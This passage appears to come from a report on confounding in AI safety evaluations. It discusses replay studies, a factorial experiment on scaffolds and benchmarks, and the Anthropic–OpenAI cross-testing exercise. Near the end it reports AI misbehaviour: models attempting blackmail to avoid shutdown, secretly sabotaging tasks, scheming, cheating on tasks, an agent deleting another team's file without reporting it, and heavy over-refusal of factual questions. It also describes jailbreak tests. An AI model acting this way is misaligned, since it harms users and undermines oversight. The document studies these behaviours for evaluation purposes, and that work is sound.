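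| Method | 2,000 log entries, 20 randomised scores | 2,000 entries, 200 scores | 20,000 entries, 20 scores | 20,000 entries, 200 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Logs only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The biased logs gave better recommendations than the experiment when it had 20 randomised scores and slightly worse ones when it had 200, but the second difference is too small to rely on. Each repetition tested only about ten articles, and the results are noisy. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its regret with 20 scores was 0.0170 for one log size and 0.0140 for another.

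The pooled method had the best average rank over the 48 settings, but no method was best in every setting. In the second benchmark, which used stored patches for real software bugs, the ranking depended on what the reward measured. When the reward mostly measured the size and focus of a patch, the best method used the log only to learn features and learned the scores from the experiment. When the weight on fixing the bug was above about 0.25, methods that used the logged outcomes directly did better, though most of the differences were tiny.

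Biased logs can give good recommendations because a recommendation depends only on the order of the models. If generous users raise every model's score equally, the order stays the same. A safety audit usually needs actual values, such as the share of unsafe answers, and the logs were less useful for estimating these. On the summarisation benchmark, the logs-only estimate of a system's average value had a typical error of 0.048. A doubly robust correction using experimental data reduced this error to 0.039, averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 scores.

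The same correction raised the error of the experiment-only estimate from 0.084 to 0.161. Each of the 20 systems had a 1-in-20 chance of assignment, so the estimator multiplied every prediction error by 20. With 100 scores, it averaged about five such errors per system, and the noise outweighed any reduction in bias.

These results show how the methods behave when the confounding follows a known formula, but they don't measure how strong confounding is among real users. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend running a live randomised trial before choosing a method for deployment.

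### Giving both versions the same prompt

An evaluator can give the same stored prompt to two versions of a model, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. If the other conditions are also the same, the prognostic gap is zero by design. Matching is therefore often unnecessary in the laboratory.

The evaluator can also give both versions the same random numbers. A language model picks each word (or part of a word) partly at random, so one model can look better than another by chance. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used the same random numbers for every model in a comparison, so that two identical models would give identical answers. On standard benchmarks, this left the expected difference between models unchanged and needed up to 75% fewer samples. The method assumes that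 the models share a vocabulary, and the evaluator has to control how they draw their random numbers.

OpenAI has used replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader checked the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It applied the same instructions to every answer, so users' opinions of the models did not affect the score. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

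Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. An older test, built from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7. But replay was no better overall at predicting the size of the rates in GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. For example, it predicted that the model would use a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

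Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from the prompts. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and from GPT-5.2's, using the same test software for both. Any difference beyond chance must come from the conversations, so the comparison directly measures the prognostic gap, with GPT-5.4 as the reference. Rates on the two sets of conversations differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the live system, which would have remained even with identical prompts.

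### What replay leaves out

Replaying a single turn with the new model does not show how the user would have responded to its answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. The earlier turns also contain the old model's answers, so the replay may test the new model in situations that its own answers would never have led to.

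Tool use adds a further difficulty because a model can edit files or send requests, and an evaluator can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it does damage. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model identified the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

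A simulation can still omit important features of real use. The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers, and any tool that would change a record returns an invented response instead of running. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. The tests don't cover delays, side effects or lasting changes to records, so the bank still bases its deployment decisions on live results.

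Outside researchers also lack access to companies' private logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The rates they predicted were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private logs. Even a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

Propensity and prognostic scores are relevant when users choose the model version and the outcome is their rating, a change in a live system or the result of a long conversation. An analyst can adjust for baseline covariates, such as the task, the user's experience and their past ratings, but not for post-treatment variables, such as the number of messages and the user's later requests.

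## Six models tested under every combination of conditions

An evaluator who controls the test can use a full factorial design, running every model on every item under every condition. Gringras (2026) did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* with six models, four ways of calling them and four safety benchmarks, and analysed 60,112 runs. He preregistered the hypotheses and the main analysis. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed four decades of research in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and describe designs that isolate single factors as an established remedy for confounded model comparisons.

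### A propensity score of one half

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The benchmarks contain 2,617 items:

- BBQ (800 items) asks about short passages that could invite a stereotype. Some passages are ambiguous, and the right answer is then that the passage does not say.
- TruthfulQA (817 items) asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception.
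- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 items together) test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful.
- The sycophancy set (500 items) asks for an opinion after the user has described themselves and their views. An answer counts as safe if it resists the pressure to agree.

Gringras gave each model every item, both directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

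The plan therefore called for 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 runs. For any two models, each combination of item and scaffold occurs once with each model, so every run has a propensity score of 0.5. On an assignment-control plot, all the runs would lie on one vertical line. Their prognostic scores would vary widely but have the same distribution for both models, so the prognostic gap would be zero. The design also balances unmeasured features of the items, such as their difficulty.

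The design does not balance settings that depend on the model. GPT-5.2 does not accept a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, while the other five models ran at zero. Gemini's runs went through three hosting services. These settings don't overlap between models, so the experiment can't separate their effects from those of the models.

### Scaffold effects that cancel out

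Because assignment is balanced, the experiment can measure how much each condition affects the outcome. The table gives the share of safe runs under direct prompting and the change in percentage points under each scaffold. The overall rate under direct prompting is calculated from the four benchmark rates.

| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
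| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | about 76% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting data, Gringras set 2 points as the largest difference he would treat as negligible. The overall effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both fall within that margin, but this is partly because gains on some benchmarks cancel losses on others. Only 4 of the 12 results for single benchmarks are clearly within 2 points.

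The multi-agent scaffold's loss on BBQ came from passages that contain the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On ambiguous passages, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, so the loss is not simply an increase in bias. The critic is instructed to look for bias, which probably led models to answer "cannot be determined" too often. In a further test with 300 BBQ items, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied how forceful the warnings about bias were. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model, while the most forceful lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

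Map-reduce has a different problem, which is that the answer options tend to get lost when the model splits up a question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, in half of which the original question had options. Only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions included any. He then added the options to those calls for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. The change recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. It also altered the wording of the prompt, so the options alone may not explain the recovery.

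An audit could easily miss this because the logs would list these runs as multiple-choice, even though most of the calls that answered sub-questions did not include the choices. An evaluator therefore has to check the text the model received, as well as how the benchmark labels the item.

### Answer format and scoring method

Gringras measured the effect of format in a separate experiment with five of the models, leaving out Gemini. He wrote 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Each model answered both forms directly and through a scaffold in which every call included the full question, for a total of 4,400 runs. He fixed the design before collecting the data but did not preregister it with the main study.

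The last column below multiplies each format effect by 0.6 because, in the invented audit, the share of runs using open-ended items was 60 percentage points higher for B than for A. The result is how much safer (or, for the two knowledge tests, more accurate) B would appear if the two versions behaved identically.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Format effect | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
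| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | +11.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 | +3.4 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | +2.9 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | −5.5 |

The 20-point format effect in the invented audit is thus realistic for sycophancy but too large for the other tests. A correction based on sycophancy would shift MMLU scores in the wrong direction.

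The scaffold made little difference when every call included the full question. On the multiple-choice items, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both directly and through the scaffold. On the open-ended items, they gave 843 directly and 837 through the scaffold.

The format effects also include the effect of a change in scoring method. A program compared each multiple-choice answer with a key, while a language model judged the open-ended answers under instructions written for each benchmark. Open-ended answers may be safer, or the judge may be more lenient than the key. Because the scoring method always changed with the format, no statistical adjustment can separate these two explanations. An evaluator could separate them by having the judge grade the multiple-choice answers too.

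The questions about AI were meant to detect a lenient judge, because leniency should raise their open-ended scores too. But there were only ten of them, and the 95% interval for their format effect runs from −16 to +15 points. Even a precise control could have missed a judge that was strict about facts and lenient about opinions.

The combined effect may be the right one to use in an audit. If version B had more open-ended items and the same judge scored them, its advantage would include both the change in answers and any leniency by the judge. The measured effects would not apply to a test with a different judge.

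The scoring method can also change the results even when the models' answers stay the same. An early version of the study used keywords to detect refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench. Over 11,622 answers, the keyword method's agreement with the language-model judge was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gringras found that relying on keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four findings.

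The same scoring rule can affect two systems differently. In a side test of commercial agent software, a program looked for a single capital letter as the answer. When a reply began "I can determine that", the program took "I" to be the chosen option. One product gave long replies and the other usually gave a single letter, so the error affected only the first. The gap between their scores was 48 points, and it fell to 15 after Gringras fixed the program. An audit would have recorded the same scoring method for both products and found no imbalance.

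The paper's estimate of the format effect on BBQ fell from 16.2 points in the June version to 4.8 in the October revision. The open-ended rate stayed at 99.2%, while the multiple-choice rate rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. With the June estimate, the false difference in the table would have been 9.7 points instead of 2.9.

### Why a large share of variance is not confounding

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Benchmarks strongly affect whether a run is safe, but like difficulty in the invented audit, they do not bias the comparison, because every model was due to take all four benchmarks in the same proportions. The larger percentage is therefore not a reason for an audit to worry about benchmarks and ignore scaffolds.

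Scaffolds, by contrast, explain only half a percent of the variation, but they could create a false difference larger than many real improvements. If one version of a model ran directly and another only under map-reduce, the false difference would be 7.3 points on average and 19.3 on TruthfulQA.

The scaffold explains little of the variance in outcomes because each run is either safe or unsafe, so individual runs vary much more than the scaffolds' averages do. About three quarters of all runs were safe, which gives a variance of roughly 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. The scaffolds' average effects are 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points, and the variance of those four numbers, as proportions, is about 0.0009. Dividing this by 0.19 gives the scaffold's share, about 0.5%. Nearly all the rest is variation between runs under the same scaffold, which averages out or affects both versions equally when the design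 is balanced.

The share also depends on which conditions the experimenter includes. Without map-reduce, the scaffold's share would have been close to zero, but that figure would not measure the bias in a comparison where one version had used map-reduce.

### When models respond differently

Average effects can also mislead because the same condition can help one model and harm another. Map-reduce changed resistance to sycophancy by only 0.2 points on average, but it had large effects in opposite directions on two models.

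| Share of runs resisting sycophancy | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Opus's lead | 38.0 points | 2.4 points | |

If an evaluator had tested Opus directly and Llama 4 under map-reduce, Llama 4 would have scored 29.8% and Opus 49.0%, a raw difference of −19.2 points. With Opus as the reference, the prognostic gap is −16.8 points, and subtracting it leaves Llama 4 behind by 2.4 points. With Llama 4 as the reference, the gap is +18.8 points, and subtracting it leaves Llama 4 behind by 38 points. Both adjusted differences are correct, the first for map-reduce and the second for direct testing. The evaluator would need all four results to see how much the difference between the models depends on the scaffold.

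This is why the audit fits the prognostic model to the reference version's runs alone. Suppose map-reduce's share of runs were 60 percentage points higher for B than for A. A model fitted on all the systems together, with one average effect for map-reduce, would estimate the prognostic gap at 0.1 points. The true gap would be −10.1 points if A were Opus and +11.3 if A were Llama 4. Two successive versions from one developer may be more alike than Opus and Llama 4, but this experiment did not include such a pair.

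Format effects vary between models too. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus on multiple-choice sycophancy items (57.1% against 42.1%) but worse on the open-ended versions of the same items (60.0% against 75.0%). A 60-point imbalance in format would create a prognostic gap of 1.7 points with GPT-5.2 as the reference and 19.7 with Opus, so the average figure of 11.8 is a poor estimate for either model.

Gringras looked for the cause of the map-reduce result in the sub-questions that models wrote. Some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, so the calls that answered them saw the user's views again. This happened for 50.4% of items with Opus and 25.8% with Llama 4. Opus resisted sycophancy in 18.7% of runs when its sub-questions repeated the user's views and 46.0% when they did not. For Llama 4, the rates were 12.4% when they did and 35.8% when they did not.

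This explains only part of the difference between the models. If Opus had repeated the user's views as rarely as Llama 4 did, and its two rates of resistance had stayed the same, it would have resisted in about 39% of runs, still 10 points below its direct rate. The analysis was exploratory and used text patterns to detect the views. The items whose sub-questions repeated the views may also have been harder to begin with.

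The model writes the sub-questions during the run, so their content is a post-treatment variable and can't go into the prognostic score. An evaluator might guess from the original item that a model will repeat the user's views, but has to run each model to find out how often it does.

### Losing balance after the runs

The planned design was perfectly balanced, but the data that Gringras analysed were not. He excluded 2,696 runs:

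- 2,000 sycophancy runs labelled Gemini 3 Pro, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them
- 625 empty answers, 519 of which had reached the output limit
- 66 sycophancy runs of GPT-5.2 whose stored prompt belonged to another item
- 5 runs that the judge could not score

The 2,000 mislabelled runs are an error in the treatment variable. The June version of the paper still included them, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro resisted sycophancy in only 6.0% of direct runs, the lowest rate of any model. Neither the propensity score nor the prognostic score could have exposed the mistake, because these runs used the same items and scaffolds as every other model's. To catch such errors, an evaluator has to compare, for every run, the model requested with the model the provider says it served.

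Excluding these runs was right, but it left Gemini with no results on sycophancy, the benchmark with by far the lowest scores. In the revised results for direct prompting, Gemini's overall safe rate is 89.6% on three benchmarks and Opus's is 85.2% on four, so Gemini appears 4.4 points safer.

The audit reverses this ranking. Sycophancy items made up 500 of Opus's 2,617 direct runs, and Opus was safe on 49.0% of them, so its rate on the other three benchmarks must have been about 94%. With Opus as the reference, the prognostic gap is 94 − 85, or nearly 9 points. Subtracting this gap from the raw difference makes Gemini about 4 points less safe than Opus. The choice of benchmark caused no bias in the planned design, but the exclusions made it a confounder.

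The comparison covers only the three shared benchmarks. The probability that a run on a sycophancy item belongs to Gemini 3 Pro is now zero, so the data can't show how the model would have compared on all four benchmarks.

The empty answers are harder to deal with because whether an answer is empty depends on the model, so excluding these runs selects on a post-treatment variable. Opus lost only 26 of its 10,468 planned runs. Apart from the missing sycophancy items, Gemini lost between 62 and 137 of its 2,117 runs in each configuration. If all of Gemini's missing direct runs on the other benchmarks counted as unsafe, its safety rate would fall from 89.6% to between 84% and 87%. An evaluator can report both figures, since an empty answer may be harmless in one use and a failure in another.

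### How far the results generalise

Even a complete factorial experiment covers only the conditions that the experimenter chose. Gringras therefore estimated whether the models' average scores would keep their relative positions with other scaffolds and benchmarks. He used a generalizability coefficient, which can be written as

G = variance of lasting differences between models / (that variance + variance due to the chosen conditions)

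A value of 1 would mean that the models' relative positions did not depend on the chosen conditions. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It uses five models, excluding Gemini because of the missing sycophancy runs. The estimated standard deviation of lasting differences is about 2.6 points. By the formula, the standard deviation due to the choice of conditions would be about 4.5 points.

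The interval is too wide to show whether an overall safety score is nearly useless or quite reliable. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was zero in the data before exclusions. Gringras projects that using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the estimate to only 0.51. He argues against basing a model's release on a single combined score, and the evidence supports him, at least for this set of tests.

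Gringras also discloses that he built the evaluation software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Small choices about prompts and answer extraction may favor Opus, and balancing items and scaffolds would not remove that advantage because all the runs used the same software. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. So the map-reduce result does not depend on Opus, but this check can't show whether Opus's own scores are too high. Gringras recommends repeating the study with software built using a different model.

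The sycophancy items raise a similar concern, because an earlier Claude model wrote them. This may have made them easier or harder for Opus than for the other models.

The scaffolds were simple versions of common designs, without web search or the other tools that commercial products use. Each came with its own instructions, so the experiment measures the combined effect of scaffold and instructions. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, and the size of the format effect differs among them. Gringras did not test deception or help with weapons, where a change of format could have a larger, smaller or opposite effect.

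## Two companies testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Gringras could give all his models the same items and scaffolds, but a company testing a rival's model can use only the features the rival offers, and it knows its own models better. Some conditions therefore existed for only one company's models, and weighting cannot correct for this because the other company's models have no results under those conditions to reweight.

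### What the companies found

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It left out o3-pro because, VentureBeat reported, that model was incompatible with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared their results with those of its own four models. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the exercise is now of interest mainly for its methods.

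OpenAI (2025) ran four kinds of test:

- Instruction hierarchy tests check whether a model keeps to its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, when a user pushes against it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score for protecting a password. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the system prompt.
- Jailbreak tests use prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The Claude models scored a little lower than o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse.
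- Hallucination tests ask for facts. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered far more of them and made more errors.
- Scheming tests put a model in simulated jobs where it could break a promise or lie about its work. OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model. The lowest rates of scheming belonged to o3 and Sonnet 4, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

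Anthropic used simulated conversations, hand-built scenarios and an AI investigator that ran 50 audits of about 100 turns on each model. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. Every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. In extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time, and Sonnet 4 less than 1%.

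Each company reported some results that favoured its rival. This counts against deliberate bias, but the test conditions could still have favoured one side.

### The conditions behind the results

OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". The table lists conditions from both halves of the exercise. A condition is linked to the model if the condition or its availability differed between the companies' models, and to the outcome if it can change the share of safe runs.

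| Condition | Linked to | What the companies documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer message, an extra layer of instructions | Both | Only OpenAI's models accept one, and it raised their scores; OpenAI left it out of the comparison | |
| Prefilling, where the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer | Both | Outsiders cannot do this through OpenAI's API | It makes some failures more likely |
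| Reasoning mode | Both | Usually on for Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not reason; switching it off changed some of Claude's results | |
| Relaxed safeguards | Both | Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model | The remaining safeguards differed |
| Evaluators' familiarity with the model | Both | OpenAI names it as an obstacle to fair comparison | Its size and direction |
| Public API | Model | OpenAI reached the Claude models this way | It did not affect the answers |
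| No browsing in the hallucination tests | Outcome | All the models do very well when they can browse | Models built to browse lose more |
| Prompts found by attacking OpenAI's models | Outcome | OpenAI used the same prompts on all models | They are harder for OpenAI's models |
| Automated grader | Outcome | It made more errors on Claude's answers | |
| Text-based scaffold | Outcome | It may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage | Anthropic used it for all the models |
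| 100 runs per scheming scenario | Neither | The same for every model | It affects only how noisy the rates are |

Differences in reasoning mode can easily confound a comparison between models. In one test, the models played a maths tutor who had to avoid giving away the answer while a simulated student tried to talk them into it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. Because both the model and the mode differed, this result alone does not show which one mattered. In the scheming tests, OpenAI ran Opus 4 with reasoning on and off, and it did better with reasoning off.

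### Equal settings with unequal effects

Four conditions in the table are linked only to the outcome because the evaluators set them the same way for every model. They can still favour one company, and the propensity score does not show this.

OpenAI created its test of conflicts between system and user by having people attack particular OpenAI models until they found conversations that worked. It then replayed the user's side of those conversations to every model. Suppose that models A and B each fail on 10% of all prompts, and that whether a prompt succeeds against one is independent of whether it succeeds against the other. Testers attack A until they have 100 prompts that defeat it. If A fails on all of them again, B will fail on about 10, so B will look about 90 percentage points safer than A even though the two are equally safe.

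The audit would miss this because every prompt runs once on each model, which makes every propensity score one half and the prognostic gap zero. The 90-point difference is the true effect of replacing A with B on those 100 prompts, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on other prompts. The remedy is to add 100 prompts found by attacking B in the same way. Each model would then fail on about 110 of the 200.

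OpenAI expected the Claude models to do well on its conflict test for this reason. Almost all the scheming scenarios have the same weakness, because their designers developed them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Yet the Claude models had no clear advantage on those scenarios. The scenarios may have been equally hard for all the models, or they may have hidden a real advantage of OpenAI's models. Scenarios developed against Claude could show which explanation is right.

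The grader is another example. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises, and scored each model on the most harmful 10% of attempts. This greatly magnifies grading errors. If the grader wrongly marks 5% of a faultless model's answers as fully harmful, and these errors are spread evenly over the questions, they make up half of that 10% and lower the model's score from 1 to 0.5.

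OpenAI's staff read many of the errors and concluded that grading mistakes explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader tended to misjudge answers that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away tenants he despised, including people with disabilities. Opus 4 instead explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI's conclusion is credible partly because it favours a competitor. But if the staff read only answers marked as failures, they could not have found harmful answers that the grader had wrongly passed.

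Refusals make the hallucination results harder to compare. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but they did not answer the same questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each refused about a third of the history questions, while Opus 4 refused 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. Music was among the hardest topics for nearly all the models, and they did relatively well on history. The Claude models therefore answered an easier set of questions, and o3 would probably have been more accurate on that set.

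Whether a model answers a question is a post-treatment variable, so comparing models only on answered questions can mislead, even within one topic. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals over all the questions. Readers can then decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

Anthropic's sabotage test involved a similar choice about whether to adjust for ability. The Claude models succeeded more often at secretly sabotaging a task, mainly because they were more capable agents. After adjusting for general ability, Anthropic found o4-mini relatively effective. Ability is part of the model, so the unadjusted rate is the better guide to how much damage a model could do. The adjusted rate helps with the narrower question of whether a model is unusually good at evading oversight for its ability.

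### Conditions that only one model can have

The developer message shows the limits of adjustment most clearly. In the tutoring test it took o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI compared the models using system messages alone. Suppose an evaluator had instead kept some runs with the extra feature. In this invented example, B can use the feature and A cannot:

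| Runs | Model A | Model B | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 1,000 runs, 80% safe | 700 runs, 77% safe | 0.41 |
| With the feature | None | 300 runs, 87% safe | 1 |

Both models are safe in 80% of their runs. Comparing them under B's conditions requires knowing how A would do with the feature, but the table has no runs of A with it. Inverse-probability weighting therefore has no runs of A to weight, and overlap weighting drops B's 300 runs with the feature. Collecting more runs on the same plan would not fill this gap.

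The evaluator should first ask whether anyone can fill the empty cell. Anthropic could not prefill the answers of OpenAI's models through the public API, but OpenAI might have been able to run those tests itself. Nobody could test GPT-4o in a reasoning mode, because it doesn't have one. If the cell has to stay empty, the evaluator has three options.

The most cautious option is to restrict the claim to the conditions that both models shared. In the example, the claim would be that B is 3 points less safe than A without the feature. OpenAI chose this option when it left out the developer message. But people may not use the models under those conditions. A business that builds on GPT-4.1 can write a developer message, so OpenAI's comparison understates how well the model would do in that setting.

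The evaluator could also use a prognostic model to extrapolate how A would behave with the feature. The feature raises B's safe rate by 10 points. If it would do the same for A, A would be safe in 90% of runs with the feature. Under B's mix of conditions, A would then be safe in 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83% of runs, so B is again 3 points less safe. But if the feature would have no effect on A, the two models tie at 80%. The evaluator cannot tell from the data which assumption is right.

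The exercise gives a reason to distrust such extrapolation between companies. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than its other models did, so a prognostic model fitted to OpenAI's models would predict that reasoning helps. Yet in one jailbreak test the Claude models did better with reasoning off. Map-reduce likewise had opposite effects on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in Gringras's experiment. Extrapolation is easier to defend between successive versions of one developer's model, if someone has measured the feature's effect on a closely related model.

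The third option is to report worst-case limits, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. Let q be A's unknown safe rate with the feature. Under B's mix of conditions, A's rate would be

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × q

Since q is between 0 and 100%, A's rate is between 56% and 86%. B's rate is 80%, so B is between 24 points safer and 6 points less safe than A. This range is 30 points wide because 30% of B's runs have no counterpart. In general, the width equals the unmatched share. More runs would reduce the chance error around each limit but would not narrow the range.

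A defensible assumption can narrow these ranges. If the evaluator has good reason to think A would be safe at least 60% of the time with the feature, A's rate is between 74% and 86%, and B is between 6 points safer and 6 points less safe than A.

Without such an assumption, some conclusions are impossible whatever the results of the shared runs. Even if A were safe in every shared run, its lower limit would be only 70%, so these limits could not prove that B, at 80%, is less safe than A. If a condition separates the two models completely, every run is unmatched and the limits span 100 points. This would apply to the public API if OpenAI tested its own models by another route. The evaluator would then have to argue from knowledge of the software that the condition does not bias the comparison.

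A sensible report would lead with the restricted comparison and give the worst-case limits beside it. It should state the assumption behind any extrapolated figure next to that figure.

### Equal settings or equal tuning effort

Testing models under identical settings can be unfair, because models need different prompts or scaffolds to perform well. Most of Anthropic's tests used text-based scaffolds that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice for its API. If this handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models, o3's lead over Opus 4 is more impressive than it looks, and some of o4-mini's poor results may come from the scaffold.

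The objection is sound, but a fixed protocol is still useful, because fixed and tuned settings serve different purposes. A company that wants to put a new model into its existing software, with the same prompts and tools, needs a comparison under one fixed protocol. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) ran many models in one common scaffold to measure cheating on programming problems. A company building a product from scratch will adapt the software to whichever model it buys, so it needs to know how each model performs at its best, with settings tuned to it.

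For the second question, the evaluator should put equal effort into tuning each model, perhaps with 20 candidate prompts and the same number of practice runs. The evaluator then picks the best prompt for each model, freezes it and tests both models on new items. Suppose that with a common prompt, A is safe in 80% of runs and B in 70%, but after tuning, A reaches 82% and B 88%. A is then the safer choice for the existing software and B for the new product.

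After tuning, the two models may have no prompt in common, in which case the propensity score for each prompt is 0 or 1. The treatment is now the model together with the prompt that a fixed procedure chose for it, so this is not a failure of overlap. The chosen prompt depends on the model, so it is a post-treatment variable. The tuning budget, the practice items and the rule for choosing the winning prompt have to match between the models.

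Spending equal hours on each model may not equalize effort, because an OpenAI engineer who has worked with o3 for months will get more out of a day with it than out of a day with Opus 4. To remove this difference in familiarity, each developer could tune its own model within the same budget while a third party keeps the final test items secret. One company's engineers may still be better at tuning.

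For a safety test, the evaluator also has to define "at its best", because an operator tunes a model to behave safely while an attacker tunes prompts to make it fail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that some of Anthropic's misuse tests used a system prompt that encouraged the model to comply. Such results tell us more about how a model behaves for an operator who wants it to be permissive than for one who writes careful instructions. If the concern is attackers, the evaluator should give them the same time and number of attempts against each model and let them adapt their attacks. OpenAI's conflict test did not meet this standard, because the attacks were made for OpenAI's own models and then reused on the Claude models.

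### Later comparisons and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

In later comparisons across companies, one team has mostly tested several developers' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, described frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios. The institute also tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). This could reduce the gap in familiarity, at least for Anthropic's models.

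In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

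The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's rate is its average across the scenarios. Among 20 models, rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

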